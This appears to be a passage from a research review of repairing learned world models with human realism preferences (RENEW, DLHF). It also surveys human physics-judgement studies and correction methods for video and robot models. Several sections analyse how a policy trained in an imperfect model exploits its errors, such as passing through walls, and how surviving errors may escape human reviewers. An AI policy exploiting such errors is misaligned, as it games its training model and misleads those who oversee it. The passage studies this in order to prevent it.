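Larger values of K did worse mainly because of how the experiments count and batch the labels. Each training step uses 64 starting states, which give 64 labels at K = 2 and 448 at K = 8. A budget of 100,000 labels therefore lasts 1,562 steps at K = 2 and 223 at K = 8. In the experiments from scratch, the error rose with K for both methods in all three environments, and on Sokoban RENEW's error rose from 0.079 to 0.222.

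For a human judge, choices are a more natural unit than labels. Picking the best of K = 8 predictions is one choice but produces seven labels, so 10,000 labels take about 1,430 choices at K = 8 and 10,000 at K = 2. The experiments never compare values of K at an equal number of choices. In the maze experiment, the 1,600 labels came from about 530 choices among four predictions. Bhamidipaty and colleagues suggest that K = 4 may have understated RENEW's advantage there, since K = 2 did best in the experiments from scratch. But K = 2 helped uniform questions about as much, so using it in the maze might not have changed RENEW's advantage.

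The treatment of ties made no consistent difference. By default, RENEW left a pair out of training when its two predictions were equally wrong. With this default, on Sokoban models trained from scratch on 10,000 labels, RENEW's error was 0.078, against 0.115 for questions chosen uniformly. When both methods included ties, the errors were 0.085 and 0.086. The intervals are too wide to tell whether including ties removes RENEW's advantage.

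### Prediction error and the policy

The paper's abstract lists "reducing exploitation in pretrained world models" among RENEW's benefits, but Bhamidipaty and colleagues didn't train a policy in any of the repaired models, so they measured neither a policy's return nor whether it exploited the model. They measured prediction error and disagreement, which they describe as conditions that give rise to exploitation. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates evidence about a model's predictions, which is the only kind RENEW has, from evidence about planning and behaviour, because a prediction error does harm only by affecting a decision.

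The missing experiment would be easy to run in a maze. It would train one policy each in the pretrained model, the model finetuned with uniform questions and RENEW's model, then run all three policies in the true maze. If RENEW reduces exploitation, its policy should show a smaller gap between imagined and real return. The other two policies would also show whether finetuning had changed the ranking.

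Better predictions often don't lead to better decisions. Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, trained existing world models for five more epochs and tracked both their one-step error and how often a planner using them succeeded. On a task that involved moving through a doorway, the error fell by 93% while planning success changed by −0.7 percentage points (interval −4.2 to +3.1). On a block-pushing task, the first epoch cut the error by 32% and raised success from 90.0% to 94.4%. The error kept falling, but its correlation with success across the next 15 checkpoints was −0.01.

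Planning stopped improving after the first epoch even from starting positions with little training data, where success began at only 80%. Each evaluation used 50 trajectories, so gains smaller than about 4 to 7 points may have gone undetected. Cheung and He also tried an approach similar to RENEW's, adding recordings of rare block positions so that thinly covered areas made up 44% of the training data instead of 27%. Planning success there did not change detectably, but neither did the error in the predicted block position, so the experiment is weak evidence of what a successful repair would do.

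Two models that predict equally well can also produce very different policies. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts experiments in which Lambert and colleagues altered a model so that its likelihood stayed the same but the return halved. In *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026), a model of a simulated lunar lander kept getting better at prediction while the return of a planner using it could rise and then collapse. *DRILL* (2026) trains robot world models directly for the return of the policies that learn from them, and reports more successful policies despite larger pixel errors.

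Repairing a robot model with real outcomes has had a similar result. Xu and colleagues improved a model's ability to tell successful actions from failures, but the robot's average success rate was 96.6%. Ordinary finetuning reached 96.8%, which left little room for improvement.

None of these experiments used preferences, and a maze may be a more favourable case. Wang found that planning was insensitive to prediction error, but limits this finding to settings where the agent sees only part of the state and costs change abruptly. Wang expects accuracy to matter more in fully observable tasks with smooth dynamics. The maze is fully observable, although its dynamics change abruptly at walls. Removing a false opening from the model should help a policy that would otherwise use it. Average accuracy doesn't show whether RENEW removes those openings or corrects moves that no good policy would make.

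### Errors that draw few questions

The drop in disagreement is weaker evidence than the drop in error that the model has been repaired. RENEW selects the states where the networks disagree and trains the networks on answers about those states, so their predictions should converge there more or less by design, even if they converge on something false. The paper also illustrates the drop in disagreement with a map of a single maze, while its accuracy figures are averages over ten runs.

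An error that all the networks share with confidence draws few questions. Go back to the small maze with 11 cells where the robot can act, and suppose every network predicts that pushing right in the top row takes the robot through the wall. The average disagreement is 0.01 in the cell next to the wall and 0.20 in each of the other ten. Out of 1,600 questions, uniform selection would ask about 36 about that push. RENEW would ask

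1,600 × (0.01 / 2.01) × 1/4 ≈ 2

Later rounds would correct this imbalance if disagreement fell in the other cells, because the cell by the wall would then get a larger share of the questions. But more questions may not be enough. If the model gives the robot only a 1% chance of staying put, even 36 questions would include that outcome less than once on average. A larger K would help, but even with eight samples per question, the right outcome would be missing from 92% of questions.

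When no sample is right, the judge can only pick the least wrong one. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.60 to passing through the wall, 0.39 to jumping straight to G and 0.01 to staying put. About 47% of pairs then compare the two impossible outcomes, and a judge who prefers the outcome closer to the truth picks passing through the wall. Training on these answers makes passing through the wall more probable relative to the jump, and a policy can still use it as a shortcut. Letting the judge reject every option would at least prevent this, but the DLHF loss can't use that answer because it depends only on differences between the options.

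### The errors that remain

The safe horizon from *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* barely changes with an improvement like RENEW's, because a single wholly wrong transition limits it to 1 + ε, whatever the average accuracy. An accuracy of 97.2% in a maze with 400 cell-action pairs leaves about 11 wrong transitions. With a tolerance of ε = 0.1, one wholly wrong transition among them limits the safe horizon to 1.1, which corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.09. A robot with that discount factor would give almost no weight to anything beyond its next move. Even if the model gave the true outcome of that transition a probability of one half, the safe horizon would be only 1.2.

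This is a worst-case guarantee, and the practical risk could fall well before the last error is gone. Suppose that each wrong transition in a 10 × 10 maze independently has a 10% chance of opening a profitable shortcut. The pretrained model has about 50 wrong transitions, uniform questions leave about 27 and RENEW leaves about 11. The chances of at least one profitable shortcut are

- 1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99% for the pretrained model,
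- 1 − 0.9²⁷ ≈ 94% after uniform questions,
- 1 − 0.9¹¹ ≈ 69% after RENEW.

On these assumptions, RENEW removes more than three quarters of the errors, but the policy still usually exploits one that remains. The result could be better or worse in practice, depending on which errors are left. RENEW is most likely to miss shared, confident errors, which an uncertainty penalty would also miss.

RENEW's selection rule also does not account for how a policy would use an error. It gives an imaginary wall in a corner the same priority as a false opening next to G if the networks disagree equally about both, and it picks actions at random instead of following a policy. The advantage is that one repaired model could serve many tasks, including those whose rewards nobody has written yet. For a known task, a designer could train a policy in the current model, ask about the transitions in its imagined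 rollouts, and repeat after each repair, much as PBRR does for rewards. Those questions would cover a shared error whenever the policy relied on it, even if the networks agreed completely, but the judge would still need to see a correct alternative.

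## Whether people can judge the dynamics

The judge in RENEW's experiments was a program that never makes a mistake, but the argument for the method assumes human judges. Bhamidipaty and colleagues write that demonstrating correct behaviour takes expertise, whereas spotting wrong dynamics is often trivial. They mean coarse errors, such as objects that pass through solid surfaces or vanish between frames, and do not aim to correct subtle ones, such as errors in fluid dynamics.

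### Staged videos with a known answer

Some of the evidence comes from experiments in which psychologists show infants possible and impossible events and treat a longer look as a sign of surprise. *Origins of Knowledge* (Spelke, Breinlinger and colleagues, 1992) and *Infants' Reasoning about Hidden Objects* (Baillargeon, 2004) argue from such experiments that young infants already expect objects to keep existing and not to pass through one another. *IntPhys 2019* (Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues, 2018) dates the first of these expectations to 2 to 4 months and a grasp of gravity and inertia to 8 to 10 months. But the infant studies measure looking time rather than answers to questions, and they give no error rate for adults.

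Riochet's team also asked 540 adults online to rate the plausibility of 40 short computer-generated clips each. In the impossible clips, an object appeared or vanished, changed shape, or jumped from one place to another. Participants were wrong 18% to 28% of the time when this happened in plain view, and 30% to 47% of the time when it happened behind a screen. Guessing would be wrong about 50% of the time. These results are less favourable than Bhamidipaty and colleagues suggest when they cite the paper for the claim that people recognise gross violations "immediately and effortlessly".

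In *IntPhys 2*, Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) got much better results with 1,416 videos that were more realistic and about ten seconds long each. Three people rated each video, and the majority rating counted. The table shows error rates from both studies.

| Rule that the impossible videos break | Riochet and colleagues, plain view | Same study, behind a screen | Bordes and colleagues, fixed camera | Same study, moving camera |
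|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects keep existing | 18% | 30% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Objects keep their shape | 22% | 30% | 2.9% | 9.6% |
| Objects move continuously | 28% | 47% | 1.0% | 5.6% |
| Objects are solid | not tested | not tested | 3.9% | 4.8% |

The majority vote was correct on 96.4% of the main videos and 92.4% of a harder set. If the three viewers made mistakes independently, each was right about 89% of the time on the main videos and 83% on the harder set. Voting explains only part of the improvement over the earlier study, because a majority of three people who are each wrong 30% of the time would still be wrong 22% of the time. The newer videos may have been clearer, or the viewers more careful than those in the earlier study, who took about ten seconds per clip.

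Some of the participants' mistakes suggest that when an object vanished behind a screen and later came back, they checked only that the number of objects was the same at the start and the end. A person watching a long imagined rollout could similarly miss an error if a later one cancels it out.

### Generated videos without a known answer

A staged video breaks one rule in an otherwise correct scene, whereas a learned model can get many things slightly wrong at once. The model's videos also come without correct answers to check people's judgments against, so researchers measure how often people agree with one another.

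Bhamidipaty and colleagues cite the 67,000 labels in *WorldModelBench* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that people judge physical violations reliably. In that study, 65 people cast 8,336 votes on videos from 14 models. Each vote contained eight labels: one for how well the video followed its instructions, two for picture quality and five for physics. The physics labels recorded whether objects moved without a force, deformed, flowed unnaturally, passed through each other or floated.

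Li and colleagues converted the total scores into comparisons between videos made from the same prompt. Two voters picked the same winner 70% of the time. If every comparison had a right answer and voters made independent mistakes, each voter would be right about 82% of the time, which is moderate reliability at best. The total also includes the scores for instructions and picture quality, so the agreement rate does not measure the reliability of the physics labels alone. The study supports using non-experts, since about 95% of ordinary votes fell within one standard deviation of the experts' average, compared with 96% of the experts' own votes.

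Studies that ask about physics separately report similar agreement. In *VideoPhy* (2024), annotators agreed 70% of the time about whether a video followed physical common sense and 75% about whether it matched its prompt. For *VideoPhy-2*, Bansal, Peng and colleagues (2025) hired 12 workers who had passed a qualifying test, and their agreement ranged from 75% to 80% across tasks.

In *PhyProbe* (2026), four annotators compared pairs of videos, which is closer to what annotators do in DLHF. Any two of them agreed on 77.5% of the pairs on average. All four agreed on 51 of the 85 pairs, and the published counts imply that they split evenly on 13.

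People's judgements can become less consistent when the physics is worse. In *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026), six students rated 50 generated videos on several five-point scales and agreed least about physics. Their ratings became noisier when a video broke physical laws. They may have agreed that a video was impossible but disagreed about how bad it was. RENEW's judge faces a similar problem when it must choose between two impossible options.

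Annotators may agree more when the questions are narrower. In *Do Joint Audio-Video Generation Models Understand Physics?* (2026), annotators with research experience answered specific yes-or-no questions. Their agreement on 19,232 items, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.67, compared with 0.42 for *PhyProbe*, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The comparison is loose because the yes-or-no questions also covered sound and how well the clips matched their prompts.

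### Mistakes that many people share

Agreement can also hide errors, because many adults share wrong beliefs about motion. In *Curvilinear Motion in the Absence of External Forces* (1980), McCloskey, Caramazza and Green asked students to draw the path of a ball leaving a curved tube. Many drew a path that kept curving, although the ball would go straight. In *Intuitive Physics* (1983), McCloskey, Washburn and Felch studied the belief that an object dropped by a walking person falls straight down, when in fact it keeps moving forward as it falls.

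People with such beliefs could prefer the curved path when comparing two imagined rollouts of the ball, and DLHF would then train the model to predict the curve. But choosing between finished paths may be easier than drawing one. Kaiser, Proffitt and Anderson (1985), in *Judgments of Natural and Anomalous Trajectories in the Presence and Absence of Motion*, found that people judged such paths better in motion than in still drawings. This is encouraging for comparisons of video, but less so for RENEW's single transitions, which a person might see only as one picture before the move and one after.

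Other psychologists argue that people reason soundly about physics but from noisy information. In *Simulation as an Engine of Physical Scene Understanding*, Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013) modelled judgements about towers of blocks as a mental simulation that follows roughly correct physics but uses imprecise estimates of the blocks' positions.

Even this kind of noise can push everyone's answers the same way. Suppose a tower is standing, but almost any small shift in its blocks would topple it. Most people who are unsure of the blocks' positions will expect it to fall, so asking more people would not correct the error.

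### A trial with slippery ground

Shaheen, West and Zhang tested how people's beliefs about dynamics affect their feedback (*Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, IJCAI, August 2026). Their 211 participants, mostly students at Arizona State University, planned routes for an elf who had to fetch a cookie without falling into holes. Each map was a 6-by-12 grid with 12 to 25 holes.

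The researchers computed the best plan for each map under two sets of dynamics. The elf can safely walk beside a hole on stable ground, but on slippery ground it slips towards the hole one time in three from any adjacent cell, so the best plan tends to route it away from holes.

The experiment had five steps:

1. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to maps that looked like grass or like ice.
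2. Participants answered questions about the risk of slipping and planned some routes, which gave a baseline.
3. They read a randomly chosen text, which described the ground as either stable or extremely slippery.
4. They rated from 1 to 5 how likely the elf was to slip on a route along the edge.
5. They played three feedback games in random order, with five scored rounds each. In one they chose between two routes, in another they dragged points on a route to correct it, and in the third they placed obstacles that stopped the elf's plan and forced a new one.

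Participants never saw the elf carry out a plan, so they could not learn from the games whether the ground was slippery. The study measured how closely their routes resembled the plans for slippery ground rather than those for stable ground.

A mediation analysis divides the effect of the text on feedback into an indirect part, which passes through the participant's belief, and a direct part, which is the rest. The indirect part is the effect of the text on the slip rating multiplied by the effect of the rating on feedback when the text is held constant. The effects below are in standard deviations. Negative values in the first, third and fourth rows mean that reading "stable" lowered the slip rating or moved the routes towards the stable-ground plans.

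| Effect | Maps that looked like grass | Maps that looked like ice |
|---|---|---|
| Text on slip rating | −1.326 | −0.918 |
| Slip rating on feedback | 0.448 | 0.356 |
| Indirect effect of the text on feedback | −0.593 (95% interval −0.920 to −0.292) | −0.327 (−0.547 to −0.149) |
| Direct effect of the text on feedback | −0.475 | −0.662 |

Adding the last two rows gives a large total effect, about one standard deviation in each group. The measured belief accounts for about 56% of this effect on grass and 33% on ice, though the difference between the two indirect effects could be due to chance. Shaheen and colleagues found no significant difference between the three kinds of feedback, so switching from comparisons to corrections would probably not remove the problem. However, a study of this size could have missed a modest difference.

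Random assignment makes it fairly clear that the text changed the feedback. The split between direct and indirect effects is less certain, because the researchers did not randomise the belief and measured it with a single question. Some participants may also have followed what they took to be a hint about the desired route. Shaheen and colleagues tried to limit this by describing the ground without saying which route to choose.

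The text defined how the ground worked, so the participants' beliefs about it were not false in the usual sense. The trial shows that feedback follows beliefs about dynamics, which implies that a false belief would distort it. If people chose long routes only because of an unfounded fear of slipping, a reward model trained on their feedback could wrongly represent this as a preference for long routes.

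In DLHF, the belief about dynamics is itself the training signal. Suppose the ground really is slippery but the annotators think it is stable. They then choose a safe step over a slip every time, so slips disappear from the model and the policy can send the elf along the edge. If its route crosses five cells beside holes, the elf gets past them without slipping only

(2/3)⁵ ≈ 13%

of the time. The policy may look excellent in the model, and the annotators would find its imagined rollouts perfectly realistic.

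One advantage of DLHF over learning a reward is that a designer with some reserved recordings can check the annotators' answers against them. This is possible because a claim about what happens next can be true or false, whereas a preference for long routes can't be checked this way. But the check works only where recordings exist, and DLHF is meant to supply information that the recordings lack.

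### The cost of wrong answers

Random mistakes are easier to deal with than shared ones, but they make each label less informative. A perfectly reliable choice between two equally likely answers carries one bit. If a fraction e of the answers are flipped at random, a label carries at most

1 + e·log₂ e + (1 − e)·log₂(1 − e)

bits, which is 0.53 for e = 0.1. Naive DLHF needed up to a million labels from a perfect judge, so the table shows how many noisy labels could carry the same information, if each perfect label carried a full bit.

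| Wrong answers | Bits per label, at most | Labels needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.0 million |
| 5% | 0.71 | 1.4 million |
| 10% | 0.53 | 1.9 million |
| 18% | 0.32 | 3.1 million |
| 30% | 0.12 | 8.4 million |

Bansal and colleagues paid $2,600 for about 51,000 annotations, or about 5 cents each. At that price, a million answers would cost about $51,000 and 1.9 million about $96,000. That much might be worth spending on a valuable robot, but is hard to justify for a sliding-tile puzzle.

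Several people can answer the same question to reduce random errors. If each is independently wrong 10% of the time, the majority of three is wrong 2.8% of the time, at three times the cost. Video benchmarks already collect repeated ratings. *PhyGround* (2026), for example, averaged ratings from about three people per video.

Without such a step, the judges' errors end up in the model's probabilities. In the small maze, the robot tries the shortcut through the wall if the model gives each push more than about a 16% chance of success. If the judges wrongly choose "passes through" over "stays put" in 10% of comparisons, the robot still goes around. If they do so in 18%, it heads for the wall unless the designer corrects for random answers, as Christiano and colleagues did. In Riochet and colleagues' study, 18% was people's average error rate for clips where an object appeared or vanished in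 plain view. People would probably make fewer mistakes about a plainly drawn maze than about those clips.

When most people share a misconception, taking a majority vote among more annotators makes the label more likely to be wrong. Suppose 60% of people believe that the ball keeps curving after it leaves the tube. A single annotator is then wrong 60% of the time, a majority of three is wrong 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 is wrong about 98% of the time.

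### Errors that a person can see

These studies suggest that people are most useful for catching errors like a robot crossing a wall or an object vanishing in full view, but the display still has to show the relevant object. Bhamidipaty and colleagues hope people will notice when a pedestrian disappears from a predicted scene. They mention a robotaxi that kept driving while it dragged a pedestrian trapped beneath it, because it had failed to model the person there. But a pedestrian under a car is hidden from most viewpoints, and the adults in the IntPhys study did much worse when the impossible event was out of sight.

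Small errors in friction are harder to judge. Suppose a puck slides at 2 metres per second with a friction coefficient of 0.30, and the model uses 0.33. The real puck stops after 68 centimetres and the simulated one after 62. Over a single step of a twentieth of a second, their positions differ by 0.4 millimetres. Nobody could see that difference in the single transitions that RENEW compares. Longer rollouts would make it visible, but a person who sees two pucks stop six centimetres apart may still not know which is right.

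Some states, such as a list of joint angles and speeds, have no obvious picture. A designer can draw the angles, but a still image does not show speeds, which were the main source of error in the Acrobot models. An animation would help, but the person would be judging the animation and could miss whatever it leaves out.

Even a clear display helps little when people don't know the domain. A layperson shown two possible blood pressures after a dose of medicine has no basis for choosing between them. A clinician could choose, but realism preferences were supposed to avoid the need for experts. Clinicians' expectations may also share the bias that Zhao describes in medical records, since clinicians form them by treating the same kinds of patients.

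### What a policy might exploit after a repair

If people correct only the errors they can see, a policy trained afterwards might rely more on the ones they can't. Suppose a model contains 20 errors that a policy could exploit, 16 of them visible to people, and people correct 15 of those 16. Four of the five remaining errors are then invisible. If the policy exploits one error at random, the chance that the error is invisible rises from 20% to 80%.

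Neither the RENEW experiments nor the studies of human judgement tested this conjecture. The repair in the example leaves far fewer errors to exploit, so the policy could still do better in reality. The visible errors may also have been the more valuable ones to exploit, since the policy usually gains more from passing through a wall than from a slight error in friction. But a small advantage at every step can add up over a long rollout.

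Researchers could test this by training one policy in the model before the repair and another after it, then running both in the real environment. At the transitions where each policy gained most from a model error, people who had not seen those runs would choose between the real outcome and the model's prediction. If the conjecture is right, they would choose the real outcome less often for the policy trained after the repair. In that case, a designer could not rely on people watching imagined rollouts to approve the final policy, because the errors it still exploited would look realistic to them.

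## Correcting large video and robot world models

Many world models that robot developers now use are video generators with at least a billion parameters, far larger than RENEW's maze and puzzle models. Researchers correct these large models with judgements of plausibility, automatic checks and new observations. At this scale, the method most similar to DLHF is preference training for video generators, though the preferences often come from another model or from comparison with a real recording instead of from a person.

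### Preferences about physical plausibility

*PhyDetEx* (2025) trained a model to detect physical errors in videos. The generator WanX2.1, with 1.3 billion parameters, made several videos for each text prompt, and the detector compared them to produce 2,500 preference pairs. The paper then trained the generator on these pairs with the DPO loss, which compares the generator's probabilities with those of a frozen copy.

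Most current video generators are diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it in many small steps. They don't give an exact probability for a video, so video versions of DPO instead measure how well the model removes noise added to the video. DLHF would need a similar substitute, because it scores a prediction by its log-probability.

The training also included a reconstruction loss to keep the picture quality from collapsing, a safeguard that DLHF lacks. On the VideoPhy benchmark, the retrained generator improved on both physical common sense and adherence to the prompt. When a general-purpose vision-language model replaced the detector as judge, prompt adherence improved but physical common sense got worse. Preference training with a weak judge can therefore make a model's physics less realistic.

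Two related methods make a real video the winner. *RDPO* (2025) builds its pairs from real and generated videos without annotators, partly because human judgements vary. *PhyGDPO* (2025) compares one real video with a group of m generated ones. It uses the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two options. If R is a video's score, the chance that the real one wins is

P(real wins) = exp R(real) / (exp R(real) + exp R(generated 1) + … + exp R(generated m))

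Including a real outcome in each comparison avoids a problem that RENEW has when every sampled outcome is wrong. But someone must have recorded that outcome, and the maze operator never recorded a push against the wall.

*WorldPhy* (Chu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a robotics benchmark labeled by people. Four annotators with robotics experience watched about 2,000 generated videos of robots at work and marked whether each video passed each of seven tests, six about physics and one about following the instruction. GPT-6 Astra drafted a reason for each failure, and the annotators discarded items with wrong explanations. This left over 12,000 ratings, which were used to train an automatic judge.

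The judge then scored 13 video models. All of them did worst on the two tests of whether objects respond properly to contact and whether they rest, fall and move as they should. Even the three best models failed the contact test in 14% to 17% of their videos. A video fails this test if, for example, an object rises while the gripper closes on empty space. An automatic judge like this could supply preference pairs, as the *PhyDetEx* detector did.

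### Realistic videos of the wrong action

The generators in these studies take a written prompt, sometimes with a first image, but not a robot's motor commands. According to *When Physical Preferences Meet Semantic Constraints* (2026), in over half of the pairs chosen for physical plausibility alone, the preferred video does not match its prompt. For example, a video of a glass standing on a table is physically plausible, but it is wrong if the prompt describes the glass falling.

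In a robot's world model, the action takes the place of the prompt. If the robot pushes a cup and the model shows the cup standing still, every frame may look right, so the judge has to decide which outcome would follow from the action. RENEW's options share a starting state and an action, so a person can judge them in a maze, where the action is just a direction. This is harder with the robot recordings used in *RLVR-World* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025), where each action is a list of 13 numbers for the arm and base. Few people could tell from such a list which of two videos shows the right movement.

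*Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* replayed 1,750 action sequences in a physics simulator to find their true outcomes. For six world models trained only on expert demonstrations, the error in the gripper's path rose by the equivalent of 2.2 to 4.8 centimetres when the actions differed from the experts', including a fixed penalty for visibly broken videos. A person could catch the broken videos, but others showed smooth, believable movement that did not match the commands, and a person would need to know the correct movement to reject those.

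### Rewards for matching recorded outcomes

A recording of what the action really did removes the need for a judge. In Wu and colleagues' method, the world model makes several predictions for the same recorded state and action. Each earns a reward for how closely it matches the recorded next state, and training makes the predictions that beat the group's average more probable. The strength of each update depends on

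(reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

If one of four predictions is exactly right and earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, the right one gets a normalized score of 0.75/0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. If all four are wrong, an all-or-nothing reward gives the model nothing to learn from, a problem that partial credit avoids.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on text games, where a language model with 1.5 billion parameters predicts the state after each action. The table shows how often the whole prediction was correct.

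| Model | State stays the same | State changes | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 38.9% | 24.2% | 32.9% |
| With all-or-nothing reward | 73.6% | 33.1% | 57.0% |
| With a reward designed for the task | 83.7% | 33.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-4 | 73.9% | 51.6% | 64.8% |

Most of the improvement came from the model recognising when an action has no effect. That would help at the maze wall, where pushing changes nothing. However, the model still got two thirds of the real changes wrong.

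The gains on robot video were smaller. A standard measure of visual difference fell by 9% after a few hundred training steps, and by much less after 150,000 more steps of ordinary pretraining. The share of predictions with repeated frames dropped from 48.6% to 9.9%. Wu and colleagues attribute the repetition to maximum likelihood training, because about a fifth of the symbols encoding each frame are unchanged from the previous frame.

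Rewards for accuracy can also make a model too certain, as DLHF can. On the maze's slippery floor, a model gets the highest expected all-or-nothing reward by never predicting a slip. Training penalises large changes from the original model, which would slow this shift towards certainty but not reverse it. Wu and colleagues didn't test for this directly, but when they generated 100 predictions for each case and kept the best, the original video model beat the retrained one. This suggests that the retrained model's predictions had become less varied.

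The corrected models were somewhat more useful. An agent that used one to plan its actions on websites succeeded at 14.3% of tasks, compared with 12.1% before the correction. The corrected video model also gave better estimates of how often existing robot policies succeed, though people had to judge success in its videos because an automatic judge proved unreliable. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the method helps with actions unlike the recorded ones, which is the central problem in offline learning.

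### Game engines as judges

A game engine can check some physical rules without any recording. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Game Development as a Verifiable Trajectory Data Engine*, combine such checks with human approval to train an agent that builds scenes for the Unity engine. The engine looks for overlapping objects, unstable physics and blocked paths, and a reviewer accepts or rejects the scene. If the scene passes every required check, its reward is

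0.65 × human acceptance + 0.35 × engine score

An accepted scene earns at least 0.65 and a rejected one at most 0.35, so a high engine score cannot outweigh a rejection.

With 720 training examples, scenes built with the combined reward averaged a quality score of 0.820 over eight runs, compared with 0.793 for the engine's reward alone. In a separate test, the trained model correctly predicted whether a reviewer would accept an edit for 66.5% of 200 edits, half of which were acceptable. The strongest alternative was 12 percentage points less accurate. But these accuracies come from the best of eight runs for each method, chosen on the test edits themselves, so they overstate how well a typical run would do.

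This approach corrects the agent that builds the scene, not a learned prediction of the next state. The engine calculates what happens when something moves, so the dynamics are only as good as the rules its programmers wrote. Those rules are easy to write for a maze, where they would make a learned model unnecessary, but much harder to write for cloth, food or a patient's blood pressure.

### An agent that searches for failures

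Güzel, Seidenschwarz and colleagues (2026), in *PROWL*, train an agent to find a world model's mistakes. The method comes from the company Odyssey, working with University College London, and its tests used Minecraft, where the game supplies the true outcome of every action. The world model is a video generator with 1.3 billion parameters, pretrained on recordings of people playing. The loop then runs as follows:

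1. The agent plays in the real game.
2. The world model predicts the same stretch of play from the same opening frames and actions.
3. The agent earns a reward for the difference between the predicted and real video.
4. A store of 256 trajectories keeps the failures with the highest priority.
5. At intervals, the world model trains on an equal mix of stored failures and human play. Failures that it has learned to predict then lose priority.

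The difference in step 3 includes the movement of each part of the picture, because comparing appearance alone can miss errors in motion. In one clip where the player walked and turned at the same time, two models scored almost equally on three measures of appearance, although one had two to three times the other's motion error.

Left alone, such an agent could earn a high reward with bizarre behaviour that the model will never need to predict. Güzel and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for differing from a frozen policy that imitates human players:

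c × KL(agent, human-like policy)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the human-like policy swings the camera sharply 5% of the time, an agent that does so 20% of the time has a divergence of 0.14, and one that does so 90% of the time has a divergence of 2.4. The agent therefore gets a small penalty for sometimes trying unusual actions and a large one for doing little else.

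With a weak penalty (c = 0.5), the agent learned to turn the camera roughly twice as fast as agents with stronger penalties did. The world model's errors stayed high, but training on them improved it little elsewhere. The agents with stronger penalties found 27 combinations of actions that appeared in neither the human recordings nor the human-like policy's play, none of which the weakly penalized agent found.

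To measure what the search adds, Güzel and colleagues gave another copy of the model the same amount of extra training on trajectories from the human-like policy. Lower numbers are better in every row.

| Error | Before | Extra training on human-like play | PROWL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion, three new Minecraft tasks | 28.2 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| Motion, hardest 10% of those clips | 37.1 | 31.6 | 29.4 |
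| Compressed frames, the same three tasks | 0.651 | 0.645 | 0.629 |
| Compressed frames, failures found by other agents | 0.826 | 0.727 | 0.685 |

The search helped in every row, but in three of the four, about 70% of the improvement came from the extra training on human-like play. The last row uses a different penalty and weighting from the others. Each setting had only one training run, so some of the smaller differences could be chance.

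PROWL uses the model's measured error instead of ensemble disagreement, so it can find mistakes that every network in an ensemble would share. An agent that pushed against the maze wall would expose the false opening no matter how confident the model was. But the penalty keeps the search close to human play, and a policy later trained for a task may stray further from it. The experiments cover only Minecraft, but in *Introducing PROWL*, Odyssey's own description of the method, Hawke (2026) suggests that physics simulators and real robots could also supply the true outcomes.

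### Collecting data where the learner goes

The idea behind PROWL is older than video models. In 2011, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, to train policies that imitate an expert. An imitator that makes a small mistake can drift into states the expert never visited, where it has no examples to follow. DAgger runs the imitator, records what the expert would do in each state the imitator reached, adds these actions to the training data and retrains the imitator.

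For a world model, the environment can supply the correct answers in place of the expert. *VLAW* (2026) does this with a robot. In each round, the current policy acts in the real world, and a pretrained video model trains on the results, including the failures. Each round also includes the original recordings so that the model doesn't overfit to a few new trials. Unlike PROWL's agent, the policy doesn't look for the model's errors, so the new data cover the situations it already reaches, where training depends most on the model's predictions.

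*Feedback World Model Enables Precise Guidance of Diffusion Policy* (An, Jia et al., 2026) uses real observations to correct the model's predictions without retraining it. After each action, the method compares the robot's actual state with the predicted state and uses the accumulated difference to adjust the next prediction. Suppose a robot always moves 1 centimetre further than the unadjusted model predicts, and each adjustment is half of the accumulated difference. The prediction error is then 1 centimetre on the first step, 0.5 on the second and 0.25 on the third.

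This reduced prediction error by up to 76%. Across seven simulated tasks with altered conditions, the robot's average success rate was 40% with no world model, 43% when an uncorrected model guided its actions, and 52% with the full method. The full method also changes how the model guides the robot, so the increase from 43% to 52% does not come from better predictions alone. The correction works for errors that persist from step to step. It could not account for the wall before the robot's first push, or help train a policy before deployment.

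### What each source can correct

The main differences concern which errors a source can reach and whether it needs new contact with the environment.

| Source of correction | What it needs | What it can correct | Cost per correction | Available without new interaction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People comparing predictions | A clear display and a correct option to choose | Visible errors, including some that no recording covers | Seconds of a person's time, or about 5 cents at the price Bansal and colleagues paid | Yes |
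| A trained plausibility judge | Labelled videos to train it | Errors similar to those in its training data | Computing time, once it is trained | Yes |
| Recorded outcomes | The true next state for each prediction | Errors on recorded states and actions | Computing time | Yes |
| A game engine and a reviewer | A scene that the engine can run | Broken physical rules and unsuitable scenes | Computing time, plus the reviewer's time | Yes, if the engine already represents the environment |
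| New trials (PROWL, DAgger, *VLAW*) | Safe access to the environment, or to an expert for DAgger | Any error that the trials reach | A trial, or an expert's answer | No |
| Feedback during use | An observation after each action | Errors that persist within an episode | Very little beyond running the robot | No |

New trials are the most reliable source because they show what really happens, but offline learning rules them out. Recorded outcomes are accurate and easy to obtain, but they cover only situations already in the recordings. A trained judge may generalise further, though it can be wrong in unfamiliar situations for the same reasons as the world model. The strongest argument for asking people, even though their answers are slower and less reliable, is that they can add knowledge that none of the data contain.

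### Policies tested outside the model

Most of these studies did not train a policy in the corrected model and then test it in reality. *PhyDetEx* and *PhyGDPO* trained generators that take no actions, and Güzel and colleagues did not train a policy for any task. Wu and colleagues measured a planner's success on websites. Zhou and colleagues found that data from their system improved policies by 0.8%, 10% and 48% on three simulated benchmarks. An and colleagues used real robots, but they used their model to guide an existing policy instead of training a new one.

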